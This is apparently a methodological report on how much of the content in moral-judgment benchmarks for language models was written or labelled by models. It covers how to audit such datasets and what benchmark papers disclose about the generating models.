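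### Are moral datasets unusual?

The machine-made share is 53% for moral datasets and 31.2% for benchmarks in general, but applying similar limits to the moral datasets removes most of the difference. Bean and colleagues, who reported the general figure, stopped at 2024, counted only items, and had a separate category for items modified from another benchmark.

| What counts | Moral datasets | Share |
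|---|---|---|
| Any machine-made content, all years | 24 of 45 | 53% |
| Any machine-made content, up to 2024 | 19 of 34 | 56% |
| Machine-made items, up to 2024 | 17 of 34 | 50% |
| Items that a model generated rather than altered, up to 2024 | 13 of 34 | 38% |

The remaining gap of seven percentage points amounts to two or three datasets. On this evidence, moral benchmarks are not clearly more likely than others to use model-written items.

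Even the matched figures cover somewhat different practices, because in some of the general benchmarks machine-written text is the subject of the test. TGEA, from 2021, contains about 47,000 machine-generated Chinese texts, and the task is to find and correct their errors. RAGTruth tests whether models can spot unsupported statements in machine-written answers. Both tests need machine-written text, whereas a person could have written most of the dilemmas in a moral benchmark.

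The comparison doesn't extend to labels, because Bean and colleagues did not ask who or what had produced the correct answers. Moral benchmarks may differ most from other benchmarks in their labels, since anyone can check the answer to a model-written sum by calculation, but a model's verdict on a dilemma can be checked only by asking people.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 36 (about 8%) concern alignment, which includes topics such as harmlessness. This group is closer to value evaluation than the review as a whole. The paper does not report a separate rate of machine-written items for the group, but one would be easy to calculate from the public coding sheet, which records each benchmark's topic and item source. That rate would also help to cover the wider value benchmarks that Clausen and colleagues left out.

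### Counting papers instead of datasets

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 (75%) compare the models' judgments with some reference standard. In those papers, a wrong or biased label directly affects the result.

The 52 papers use very different references, including crowdworkers' annotations and experts' judgments. Snoswell and colleagues don't say how many use a model's judgments. They describe the use of generative models to "provide judgments or augment existing datasets" as an emerging trend and cite two papers from 2024 as examples. That description covers both labels and items. An extended version of their paper has detailed comparison tables that might provide a count.

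Multiplying their 75% by the 20% of datasets with machine-made labels wouldn't produce a meaningful number, because the 75% is a share of papers, and many papers may use the same dataset.

Many studies use more than one measure. In 28 of the 69 papers (41%), researchers checked whether a model judges similar cases alike or gives the same answer when asked again. Machine-made labels can't distort these results, though machine-made items still could. Snoswell and colleagues want the field to rely less on reference answers because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. If researchers follow this advice, the origin of labels will matter less, which will make the origin of items relatively more important.

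Their data on items are also consistent with a lot of machine writing. Only 14 papers (20%) use real-world cases. More use artificial dilemmas (54%) or staged everyday scenarios (35%), which a person or a model has to write.

Machine-written datasets are easy to misclassify. In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues cite DailyDilemmas among the studies that took their scenarios from online forums, although a model wrote its dilemmas. Forum material can influence what a model writes, but a reader of that list would assume that people wrote the scenarios.

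Any count goes out of date quickly because the field is growing fast. The 69 papers include 14 from 2023 and 34 from 2024. The 12 from 2025 cover only part of the year, because the search ended in July. Snoswell and colleagues estimate that the number of papers doubles about every 14 months. At that rate, more than half of the papers published by the end of 2026 will have appeared after the search ended.

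They also welcome methods that generate new dilemmas at test time, since models may have seen the published ones in training. If a program writes new dilemmas for each model it tests, anyone counting machine-made datasets may have no fixed dataset to classify.

### What the counts leave out

None of the three reviews measured how much of each dataset is machine-made. The Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark has 40 scenarios and the dataset by Hao and colleagues has 10,000, but each would count as one dataset in a survey like these. A dataset with only a few model-written items would also count as one. The share of all moral test items that a model wrote could therefore be far above or below 53%.

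The reviews also did not weight datasets by how often researchers use them. Older human-written datasets such as ETHICS remain influential. Clausen and colleagues name five studies that use ETHICS directly and nine later datasets that build on it. If many published results still come from a few such datasets, the share of results that depend on machine-made content could be well below the share of datasets that contain it. Widely used machine-written datasets such as DailyDilemmas would have the opposite effect. Settling this would require a count of which datasets each paper ran.

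The reviews also did not record whether authors gave enough detail about the generator, such as its exact version. Clausen and colleagues come closest by separating closed models from the rest, but a paper can identify a closed model precisely or vaguely.

Poor disclosure also affects the counts, because reviewers mostly have to rely on what authors report. BiGGen Bench has no clear origin, and neither does SCiPS-QA, a set of 742 science questions whose source the reviewer entered as "Not explained" in the coding sheet on Hugging Face. Those gaps are visible, but if authors used a model and described the items as their own, a reviewer would probably record them as human-written. The opposite error seems less likely, since authors have little reason to credit a model with people's work. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

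## How to audit a set of benchmarks for machine-made content

An audit of machine-made content produces a percentage, such as the 24 of 45 moral datasets (53%) in the survey by Clausen and colleagues. Decisions about what to count can change that percentage a lot, so an auditor should make them before coding begins, in the order below, and publish them with the result.

### Define the population

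Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 conference articles and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". Screening with GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and human reviewers accepted 445 of them.

Both the search and the screening can miss relevant papers. A search of titles for "benchmark" would miss MoralChoice, because its paper is titled *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). To check the screening, Bean and colleagues sorted 50 of the 2,189 articles by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine relevant articles and rejected 39 of the 41 irrelevant ones. If it kept eight in nine relevant articles across the whole set, it lost about 55 benchmarks that belonged in the review.

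The search terms should describe the topic, not the origin of the data. An auditor who searches abstracts for "synthetic" or "LLM-generated" will mostly find papers whose abstracts mention using a model, and will overestimate the share of benchmarks with machine-made content.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (*Who Annotates in NLP?*, 2026) measured a similar effect while auditing how language-processing papers describe human annotation. They searched with 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", then drew a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues and years. About 80% of the papers from the search contained human annotation they could code, against 36% of the random sample, so the search saved a lot of reading. But some characteristics were up to 18 percentage points more or less common in the searched set than in the random sample. An auditor of moral benchmarks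 can do the same check by comparing papers found by searching for "moral", "ethical" and "values" with a modest random sample.

### Choose the unit

The auditor can count papers, datasets or items. Five datasets show how much the choice matters.

| Dataset | Items | Main writer of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Moral Assistants | 40 | Model |
| DailyDilemmas | 1,360 | Model |
| D2VBench | 10,000 | Model, with human additions |
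| Scruples, anecdotes | 32,766 | People |
| ETHICS | About 130,000 | People |

Three of the five datasets (60%) are machine-written, but they hold only 6.5% of the items. The percentage of datasets shows how often builders choose to make machine-written ones. Because the percentage of items depends mostly on the size of ETHICS, adding one more large dataset could change it greatly.

For most purposes, the dataset is the best unit to audit, with a separate column for the machine-written share of its items, because a share is much more informative than a yes or no. In MoralChoice, for example, GPT-4 wrote the 687 clear-cut scenarios. The researchers drew the 680 ambiguous ones from 100 they wrote by hand and 2,000 written by an older model, text-davinci-003. Models therefore wrote between 93% and 100% of the benchmark, depending on how many handwritten scenarios are in the final set.

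### Write the codebook

A codebook lists the questions that coders answer about each dataset and the answers they may give. It should have separate questions for items and labels. For each, coders need to record whether people wrote it, a model wrote it, a model altered it, other software produced it, or the builders took it from an older dataset. These should be separate yes-or-no questions, because several can be true at once. Coders should also copy the sentence that supports each answer.

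A cruder codebook would miss changes that a model made to items after they were first written or labelled. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) prints prompts that instruct a model to turn entries from Social-Chem-101 and MoralChoice into short case studies while keeping the ethical judgment unchanged. The Social-Chem-101 labels still come from people, but they judged the original entries rather than the case studies. A coder should therefore enter "model altered" for the items and "people, on an earlier version" for the labels. The MoralChoice entries were already mostly model-written, so a model has now worked on them twice.

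The other case is a paper that says people made its content. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) uses Moralise, a set of 2,566 image–text pairs, and describes it as manually verified to exclude AI-generated content. This is better than no statement, but manual verification may miss machine-written text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites research in which human raters did only slightly better than chance at recognising it. The right entry is "people, according to the authors", which distinguishes this claim from cases where the writing was documented.

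Every question also needs a "cannot be determined" option. Without it, coders will tend to answer "people" when a paper doesn't state the origin, which lowers the machine-made share. In the survey by Clausen and colleagues, the origin of BiGGen Bench is unclear. The machine-made share is 53% if that dataset counts as human-made and 56% if it counts as machine-made. With ten unclear datasets instead of one, the range would run from 53% to 76%, so the auditor should publish both ends.

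### Code everything twice

Two people should code each dataset independently and then discuss their differences, with a third person settling any they can't resolve. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did this for every paper they coded by hand. Bean and colleagues managed it for only 46 of their 445, but a set of 45 moral datasets is small enough for two people to code all of it.

The agreement figure has to be based on the coders' judgments before they discuss and resolve their disagreements. It should also correct for chance, especially when one answer is rare. Suppose two coders each decide that three of 45 datasets have no human source of labels, but only one dataset is on both lists. They agree on 41 of 45 datasets (91%), but two coders who each picked three datasets at random would agree on 88% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common chance-corrected score, is only 0.29.

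The form of the question also matters. Under Bean and colleagues' lenient test, the two reviewers matched on item sources for about 78% of the papers coded twice, but the reviewers' lists overlapped by only 54% on average. Separate yes-or-no questions would have shown whether the reviewers disagreed about language models or about something less important, such as which older dataset the builders had used.

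### Write to the authors and publish the sheet

Once the coders have finished, the auditor can email the people who released each dataset coded "cannot be determined". Short factual questions are the most likely to get an answer. The auditor can ask whether a language model was used to write, alter or label any part of the dataset, which version was used, and on which items. Some people won't reply. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite Belz and colleagues (2023), who put "unresponsive authors" in the title of their paper on why earlier human evaluations are so hard to reproduce.

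Authors' replies belong in their own column, with the date. If they overwrite the original codes, nobody can tell what the paper alone disclosed. Separate columns let the auditor report one percentage based on the papers alone and another that includes the replies. A dataset whose authors don't reply stays undetermined.

The last step is to publish the coding sheet, with one row per dataset, both coders' original answers, the final answer and the supporting quotation. Others can then correct individual rows or apply a narrower definition of "machine-made" without starting again. Clausen and colleagues give enough detail for readers to recount their 45 datasets and check the codes, but they do not describe how they searched for datasets or report how well coders agreed.

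### Weight by use

To reflect how much researchers rely on each dataset, the auditor can divide the total uses of machine-made datasets by the total uses of all datasets. For example, if a set has one human-written dataset that 30 papers used and two machine-written datasets that five papers each used, the machine-made share is 67% by dataset but 25% by use.

The hard part is counting how often each benchmark is used. Citations and downloads are poor measures because many papers cite a benchmark without running it, and downloads include automated tests. A better method is to take all the evaluation papers from a fixed period and record which datasets each one ran. The auditor then has to decide whether a paper that ran four datasets counts once or four times, and whether running a collection that contains part of ETHICS counts as a use of ETHICS. The second decision could change the result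 considerably because many later moral datasets incorporate older ones.

A shortcut is to select benchmarks that developers already use. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) took some of the 168 benchmarks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* from the announcements of five recent leading models, which show what developers report. However, they left out tests with inherently subjective scoring, and an auditor who copied that rule would lose most moral dilemmas.

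### How much uncertainty the percentage carries

The 53% is an exact count of the 45 datasets, apart from coding errors. It needs a margin of error only if the 45 stand in for something larger, such as all moral datasets or those that builders will publish next year. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the margin for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

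For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 24/45 and *n* = 45, the numerator is 0.576 ± 0.152 and the denominator is 1.085. The interval therefore runs from about 39% to 67%, so machine-made datasets could be a clear minority of the field or two thirds of it.

Even this range is probably too narrow. The formula assumes independent random samples, but many of the 45 datasets borrow from one another, and Clausen and colleagues did not choose them at random. An auditor would need a random sample of roughly 385 datasets to estimate the share within five percentage points either way, far more than the survey found.

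The same formula gives wide intervals for small validation sets. Bean and colleagues' screening model kept eight of nine relevant articles, so the interval for the share of relevant articles it keeps is 57% to 98%. It could have wrongly discarded between about 10 and 340 benchmarks.

A second calculation corrects for a detector that makes mistakes. The detector might be a program that flags machine-written text or a model that reads papers and codes them. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-made cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-made cases that it correctly leaves alone. The corrected rate is:

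(apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 40% of datasets. The corrected rate is 0.35 / 0.75, or about 47%. As a check, if 47 of 100 datasets are machine-made, the detector flags about 37 of them and about three of the 53 human-made ones, which makes 40.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the true specificity is 0.90, the corrected figure falls to 43%, and if the true sensitivity is 0.70, it rises to 54%. Auditors need to estimate both rates on texts like those in the audit. The formula corrects only the total, so it can't identify which flagged datasets are false alarms.

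### Use a model to read more papers

Hand coding is slow, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues provide the best available example of how to extend it. They hand-coded 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers, counting each set of judgments made on the same data under the same instructions as one task. For each task, they answered 26 questions, such as who the annotators were and whether they received training. Twelve people took part, and their working time cost an estimated €6,300.

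They then gave six language models the same questions and compared the answers with the settled human ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro performed best. It received each paper in full and produced one structured record per task. They prompted it to keep looking after it found the first description of annotation, because models otherwise tended to stop there and miss later tasks. Its chance-corrected agreement with the settled answers was 0.606, compared with 0.585 between individual people.

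They ran the model on 1,603 new papers only after this test, and it found 2,667 tasks. The run cost €8,300, or about €3 per task, compared with nearly €90 by hand.

The two agreement figures aren't quite comparable, because one compares a model with answers people had already discussed and the other compares people with each other. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared the model with individual people's original answers, its score was almost the same (0.602), but it matched a person's answer exactly less often than two people matched each other (74.8% against 79.2%). It is fair to describe the model as "about as consistent as one more human coder".

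It may do worse on harder papers. The hand-coded set left out papers with more than three tasks and papers where people couldn't agree on the number of tasks. Only 10% of its papers were on open-ended text generation, compared with 44% in the large set. The score is also an average. Agreement between people was above 0.8 for plainly stated facts such as payment, but lower where coders had to infer the answer from a vague description, as they often will when coding who wrote a dilemma.

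An audit of machine annotation would need several changes:

- **Search terms.** All 34 terms concern human work, and the model discarded papers without any. A benchmark with labels entirely from a model could therefore drop out before anyone coded it.
- **Unit.** The natural unit is one generation or labelling step. The builders of the Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark, as they explain in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, switched between two models depending on how difficult each step was. One entry for "generator" can't record that.
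- **Questions.** Annotators' age, pay and training no longer apply. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest recording the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, how much context the model received, the sampling settings and the validation procedure. For moral labels, the sheet should also record how many items people checked and whether they saw the model's answer first.
- **Test set.** The hand-coded papers must include enough machine-made datasets, and enough vague descriptions, to measure sensitivity and specificity for each question.

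An audit the size of the moral survey doesn't need model extraction. Coding 45 papers by hand would cost around €7,000, at about €150 per paper, and people would still have to code a test set before trusting a model. Model extraction makes sense for several hundred papers or more. The auditor should then keep the model's raw answers, because the audit depends on a hosted model that its provider may withdraw.

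### What detectors can establish

Auditors who read a benchmark's paper learn only what its authors disclose. Testing the items themselves is also difficult. Moral benchmarks are close to the worst case for programs that detect machine-written text, because many items are one or two sentences long and people have often edited them.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a review of research that detectors can't yet reliably separate human from model-assisted answers in crowdsourced text. Accuracy drops sharply when someone paraphrases the text or when the topic differs from the detector's training data. Text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to classify. Xu and Malkin reach a similar view, though they mention a more optimistic study, which needed longer answers and a separately trained detector for each question.

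Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many human-written items. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items presented as human-written are machine-written, and the detector has the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 used above. It would flag 80 machine-written items and 45 human-written ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

A detector is more useful for comparing groups of texts. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) applied two detection methods to seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of machine-written answers in the studies from after 2022. Nobody could have written the older answers with ChatGPT, so any that the detector flags are probably false alarms. An auditor could use moral items from 2020 as the same kind of check, provided they resemble the newer items in length and style.

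Labels are beyond the reach of any text detector. The word "wrong" looks the same whoever chose it.

*Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a finished product was trained on machine-written text, not whether a benchmark contains it. The product's training data is secret, and the product might be, for example, a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative. A classifier trained on machine-written text tends to be more confident when it labels other machine-written text. The auditor therefore trains comparison classifiers with and without machine-written data, finds the confidence level that best separates the two groups, and checks which side of that level the target falls on.

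With 200 queries, this method was right about 87% of the time for classifiers and 88% for text generators such as summarisers. A related method for statistical charts reached 97%. The classifiers sorted film reviews, news stories and spam. The auditor needed both real and machine-written text for the same task. The method gives a single yes or no for the whole product. It could help to show that someone trained a moral classifier on machine-written dilemmas, but it does not identify the dilemmas or who labelled them. Wu and colleagues exclude large language models as targets.

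The files that builders publish with a benchmark may contain better evidence, such as generation scripts, prompts and model names. Wang and colleagues built a system that downloads a benchmark's files, inspects its test items for faults and cites a file for each finding. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, it found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix. The system doesn't look for machine-made content, but an auditor could use a similar one to find it and check the cited files by hand.

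### When the authors don't know

This procedure misses some machine-made content because the benchmark's authors believe people wrote it. They paid crowdworkers, some of whom used a chatbot.

In the best-known early study, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) used a text classifier and keystroke records to estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise a text. Chatbots are an obvious tool for summarising, so the figure may not apply to moral questions. Xu and Malkin cite a later study in which 34% of participants admitted using a language model in an online survey with open-ended questions.

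Xu and Malkin found that survey participants' use of models differed greatly between platforms. In July and August 2025, they paid 250 people in the United States to answer a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. From this behaviour, they judged that under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform for research studies, had used a model for at least one written answer. On Mechanical Turk the figure was over 80%, even though every participant there had an approval rating above 98%.

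The signs can be wrong, since nobody knows for certain which answers came from a model, and each condition had only about 50 people. But a gap this large is unlikely to be due to measurement error. Because of this gap, a codebook should record the platform and date of collection, not just "crowdworkers".

Preventive measures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no use among 50 people. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as 7%, so the request may have changed little. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse. No participant used a browser agent, a program that can fill in a survey by itself, but the study took place before such agents were widely available, so a repeat today could well find more machine-written answers.

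Researchers often notice model-written answers from crowdworkers but don't always remove them. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of model use. That figure depends on how hard the researchers looked, so it doesn't measure how often crowdworkers used models. In the most experienced group, 60% reported such signs. Of the 44, only five had used detection software, while 28 had relied on an AI-like writing style and 28 on suspiciously fast completion.

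Over half of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but six kept at least some without marking them. An auditor reading the resulting papers would record that text as human-written.

All these figures concern written answers, so they apply most directly to benchmarks whose scenarios or rules crowdworkers wrote after 2022. ETHICS and Social-Chem-101 predate ChatGPT. There is no comparable measurement for workers who only choose between "wrong" and "not wrong". These workers can paste a dilemma into a chatbot and select its answer, leaving no text to examine.

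A majority vote protects such labels only if workers rarely use models. Suppose three workers judge each item, and each independently has the same chance of copying a model's answer.

| Workers who copy a model's verdict | Items where at least two of three do |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 80% | 90% |

Voting removes most of the effect of workers consulting models at the lowest rate of model use, but at the highest rate it makes the share of machine-made labels larger than the share among the workers' individual answers. Agreement between workers would also rise, because people who consult the same model will often get the same verdict, and the paper would probably report that agreement as a sign of quality.

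An auditor can seldom settle such cases afterwards. The most useful question for the authors is whether they recorded pasting, tab switching and completion times. If they didn't, the auditor can enter nothing more definite than "people, unverified" on the coding sheet.

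## What papers and dataset cards disclose about the generating model

To check a benchmark that a model wrote, a reader needs to know which model and version wrote it and what people did with the output. Six questions cover this, and the table gives example answers for the story about Dana and her neighbour's plants, as if GPT-4o had written it.

| Field | A complete answer |
|---|---|
| Stage | The model wrote the story, and five people labelled it |
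| Name | GPT-4o |
| Snapshot | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 |
| Dates and access route | 3 June 2024, through OpenAI's API (its interface for software) |
| Prompts and settings | The full prompt with any example stories, and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies |
| Raw generations and human changes | The unedited story, and a note that an editor cut its last sentence |

A total score out of six would be misleading, because one answer can't replace another. Someone can rerun the generation with the model snapshot, but they need the raw output to tell the model's wording from an editor's.

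Naming the generating model, even without its version, lets readers check whether it was also tested on items it wrote. GPT-4 wrote the clear-cut scenarios in MoralChoice, and *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* also evaluated it as one of 28 models, so readers can set aside its results on those scenarios. But "gpt-4" is an alias and doesn't identify the version, whereas text-davinci-003, which generated the ambiguous scenarios, at least has a version number in its name.

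### Three papers from the panel

Three of the panel's papers show how much disclosure varies. The entries for MoReBench come from the paper's account of how the scenarios were made and from the prompts in its appendix.

| Field | Artificial Moral Assistants | Value-Informed Actions | MoReBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Scenarios, actions, consequences and reasoning | Actions and explanations | Longer versions of existing dilemmas, and dilemmas based on collected cases |
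| Name | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Not in the text | Not given |
| Snapshot | Both | Not given | Not given |
| Dates and access route | OpenAI's API, no dates | Not given | Not given |
| Prompts and settings | Five prompts, no settings | The chosen prompt, no settings | Two prompts, no settings |
| Raw generations and human changes | Human scores and counts of defective arguments | Human ratings of 90 actions | Filtering described, no count |

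Chosen examples like these, or even the whole panel of eight, can't show how common each gap is.

The table also covers only the papers. All three link to repositories, where builders sometimes keep settings or raw output left out of the paper. An auditor should record separately what the paper, the repository and the dataset card disclose, since builders can change a repository or a card after publication.

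Clausen and colleagues give much less detail about three other panel benchmarks. They report that MACHIAVELLI and ValuePrism relied on closed models and that UniMoral did not. Their survey doesn't list model versions because they chose to discuss the data rather than technical details.

### Exact versions, but not who wrote what

*Beyond Ethical Alignment*, the paper on the Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark, identifies model versions most precisely. It names two snapshots, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 and gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, and reports that the mini model did the simpler tasks. It doesn't list those tasks, so readers can't tell which model wrote a particular scenario or argument. It also gives no generation dates, although the mini snapshot's name suggests that it was used after mid-July 2024.

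In the appendix, they also printed a prompt for each of the five steps, but without the several examples that the models received after each prompt.

Even so, they let readers check whether the generator followed its instructions. The scenario prompt specified short texts that don't state the character's possible actions or their consequences. But the story about Clara, whose father runs a financial scam, states two actions and a consequence. It ends with her wondering whether to confront him "and risk breaking their family apart" or to stay silent. A model then had to list Clara's possible actions, two of which were already in the story.

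The prompt for the arguments may help to explain why human judges flagged 74 of the 545 "satisfies" arguments as defective, but only 13 of the "contradicts" arguments. For each rule, the model had to argue first that the consequences satisfy the rule and then that they contradict it. The builders didn't test whether this fixed order caused the difference, but readers couldn't suspect it without seeing the prompt. The published counts for the "contradicts" arguments add up to 539 rather than 545.

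The builders told the judges in the instructions that a machine had written the reasoning, which may have made some judges stricter or more lenient. They also told them to start with passages that nobody had scored yet. The builders calculated agreement on "200+" samples per task, out of 1,090 arguments. If that means only a little over 200, most of the arguments may have had only one judge.

The paper's main omission is the sampling settings. It reports the batch size and graphics card used to train its small grading model, but not the temperature at which GPT-4o wrote the benchmark. Its evaluation covers only open models, to promote open research, although closed models wrote the benchmark.

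### An unnamed generator

Shen and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the 14,784 actions, although they name the models they tested, which they ran at a temperature of 0.2.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest average agreement between its stated values and its chosen actions, with an F1 of 0.56. If it also wrote the actions, it was choosing between its own sentences, which could have made its choices more consistent. Another model may well have written the actions, but readers can't rule out this effect unless they know which model did.

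Shen and colleagues are inconsistent even about which models they tested. They refer to six models in some places and seven in others, and an appendix table includes a Qwen model that is missing from the main results. Readers can catch this kind of error by comparing tables, but they have nothing to compare when a paper doesn't name the model that generated its items or labels.

They report the human checks far more fully, with separate results for each of the nine countries. Reviewers in Egypt judged only five of their ten actions harmless, while reviewers in Germany and the United States passed all ten of theirs. Ten actions per country are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, but five out of ten is low enough to cast doubt on the Egyptian items.

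It is less clear what happened to the rejected actions. The dataset still has a full pair of actions for every combination of country, topic and value, so the builders can't have deleted any without replacing them. Reviewers saw only 90 actions, so nearly all the faulty ones are probably still in the dataset.

### Prompts without a model

*MoReBench* documents in detail the models that answer and the models that grade. It compares at least a dozen candidate judges, with the accuracy and cost of each, and lists the temperature for every family of tested models that allows one to be set. But it doesn't name the model that rewrote the scenarios, either in its description of the rewriting or beside the prompts.

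Both prompts include instructions to make the choice harder by adding conflicting loyalties, time pressure and incomplete information. In a resulting story about a Himalayan expedition, the leader has "incomplete information" about a sick climber and "only minutes to decide". Scenarios generated from these prompts may be more alike than their range of topics suggests.

The prompt for the longer versions also specified 300 to 400 words and no dashes. The builders give the Himalayan story as an example of a longer version, but it has about 270 words and contains a dash. The model may not have followed the instructions, someone may have edited the story, or the builders may have used a different prompt for it. The raw generation would show whether anyone edited the story.

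Source material matters even more for the "Expert Written" scenarios, which started from collected cases. The builders say these scenarios preserve real-world examples, but their prompt told the model to raise the stakes and add "specific but believable context". In one scenario, a federal judge must sentence an embezzler after making a promise to the embezzler's daughter, a former student of the judge. Without the source case, a reader can't tell whether the daughter was in it or the model added her.

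The scenarios about advising people come from DailyDilemmas, where a model wrote the original versions. Naming the model that lengthened them would therefore identify only the second of at least two generation steps.

### What gets lost in shorter descriptions

The abstracts for MoralChoice, Value-Informed Actions, the Artificial Moral Assistants benchmark and MoReBench do not mention that a model wrote test items, and many readers never reach the appendix. The MoralChoice abstract says that the researchers designed the survey, which is true, but most people would take it to mean that they wrote the scenarios. The MoReBench abstract leaves the same impression by stressing the experts' criteria, although that emphasis is fair because the criteria are the benchmark's main contribution.

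Short descriptions of a dataset on other sites can also omit the generating model. The two-sentence description in a library's catalogue record for *MoralChoice* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2024) covers each scenario's context, two actions and labels, but doesn't mention a generating model.

The record also gives the wrong number of scenarios. It repeats the figure of 1,767 from the paper's list of contributions, but the paper's clear-cut and ambiguous scenarios add up to 1,367. The record dates the dataset to 2024, the year the library created the record, although the paper came out in 2023. That date would mislead anyone who used it to guess the version of "gpt-4".

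The record links to the builders' dataset card on Hugging Face. But someone who downloads the data and cites the catalogue could easily repeat the wrong count and date without learning that models wrote most of the scenarios.

Dataset cards on Hugging Face can carry a "machine-generated" tag for annotations. The tag helps readers find datasets with machine-made labels, but it covers only part of the first field in the six-field test and doesn't identify the model or its snapshot. For MoralChoice, an annotation tag wouldn't show that models wrote the scenarios, because people supplied the labels.

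### When even the model's involvement is unclear

Clausen and colleagues could trace only a few of the moral scenarios in BiGGen Bench, all identical to dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues had published in 2023. Outsiders can't establish whether a model wrote the rest.

Matching text in this way can identify only copied items. A new dilemma has no earlier copy to find, whether a person or a model wrote it, so the method can't help with the items whose origin is most in doubt.

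Clausen and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the data in BiGGen Bench should reflect what people think or what a moral theory requires, which was true of only three of their 45 datasets. Elsewhere in the survey, they mention BiGGen Bench alongside datasets whose scenarios researchers wrote by hand. The doubt about its origin appears in a note under their main table, so a reader who saw only the other passage would probably count it as human-written.

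### What papers leave out about human annotators

Research on human annotation gives some idea of what to expect from disclosure about generating models. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks in language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 and measured how often the papers report various details when people do the labelling, rating or writing.

| Detail | Tasks that report it |
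|---|---|
| How the annotators were recruited | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Availability of the guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Researchers usually report who did the work and how much of it there was, but they much less often report what a reader needs to judge its quality. For example, about two thirds of the tasks come without guidelines, which are the closest human equivalent of a prompt. By that standard, the three panel papers in the comparison do well on prompts, since each prints at least one.

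The figures are approximate, especially for recruitment, expertise and guidelines, which papers often describe vaguely. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also think their search may have favoured papers that take care to describe annotation, in which case the true rates are lower. A missing detail doesn't mean the step was skipped, since some researchers train their annotators and never mention it.

Papers on subjective language and social meaning, such as hate speech and bias, are the group closest to moral judgment. They reported recruitment and language proficiency slightly more often than other papers, but their reporting was not consistently better overall.

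The purpose of the annotation made a bigger difference. Papers that used people to create a dataset documented the work better than papers that used people to evaluate a model's output. This gap lasted throughout the period, and dataset papers were also more likely to report quality controls after allowing for the year of publication. Reviewing machine-written test items combines the two purposes, because people judge a model's output in order to build a dataset. Papers may therefore not describe these reviews as well as they describe ordinary dataset annotation.

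Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers give the exact model and version when models do the annotating, but they didn't measure how often papers do this. They reproduce their extraction prompt in full and release their code and data, but in the body of their own paper they identify the model that extracted all 2,667 tasks only as "Gemini-3.1-Pro", without a dated snapshot.

Clausen and colleagues checked 45 moral datasets for a different kind of disclosure, which was whether the builders explain the moral theory behind their data. One sentence on what justice means was enough to count as an explanation. Nine datasets lacked even that, and another eight had no stated theoretical basis at all, which together make up 38% of the survey. Clausen and colleagues also note that ETHICS has no demographic information about its annotators and that Social-Chem-101 has only a little.

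Neither study reports the share of value benchmarks whose builders name the generating model and its version. If more than a third of moral datasets do not define morality, even in one sentence, there is little reason to assume that builders are more careful about reporting version numbers.

### The case for saying less

Page limits give benchmark builders a reason to keep disclosure short. A complete set of raw generations would fill many pages, so it makes sense to put it in a repository. But the snapshot adds only a few characters to a model name the paper needs anyway, so page limits are a poor reason to omit it. The Artificial Moral Assistants paper gives both snapshots and the access route in one sentence. Prompts can go in an appendix, and many papers already have long appendices. The papers in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' large sample average 17 pages.

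Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, and a link to a personal repository or the name of a model that only one company uses could reveal them. Naming a public model snapshot doesn't identify the authors, because any customer can use it. Benchmark builders can name the snapshot in the submitted version and add the repository link once the paper is accepted.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that researchers shouldn't collect sensitive information they don't need just to meet demands for demographic details about annotators. This privacy concern limits what papers should disclose about the people who check machine-written items, but it doesn't apply to a model's version number.

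The best reason to withhold material is contamination, where later models train on public test items. Releasing the prompts also carries some risk, because a developer could use them with the same generator to produce thousands of similar dilemmas and train a model on those.

MoReBench planned to keep 500 of its 1,000 scenarios private to limit the exposure of test items. The paper still printed its rewriting prompts, so the team evidently considered the risk of publishing them acceptable. Naming the generator and its snapshot would have added little risk, since neither reveals any test items.

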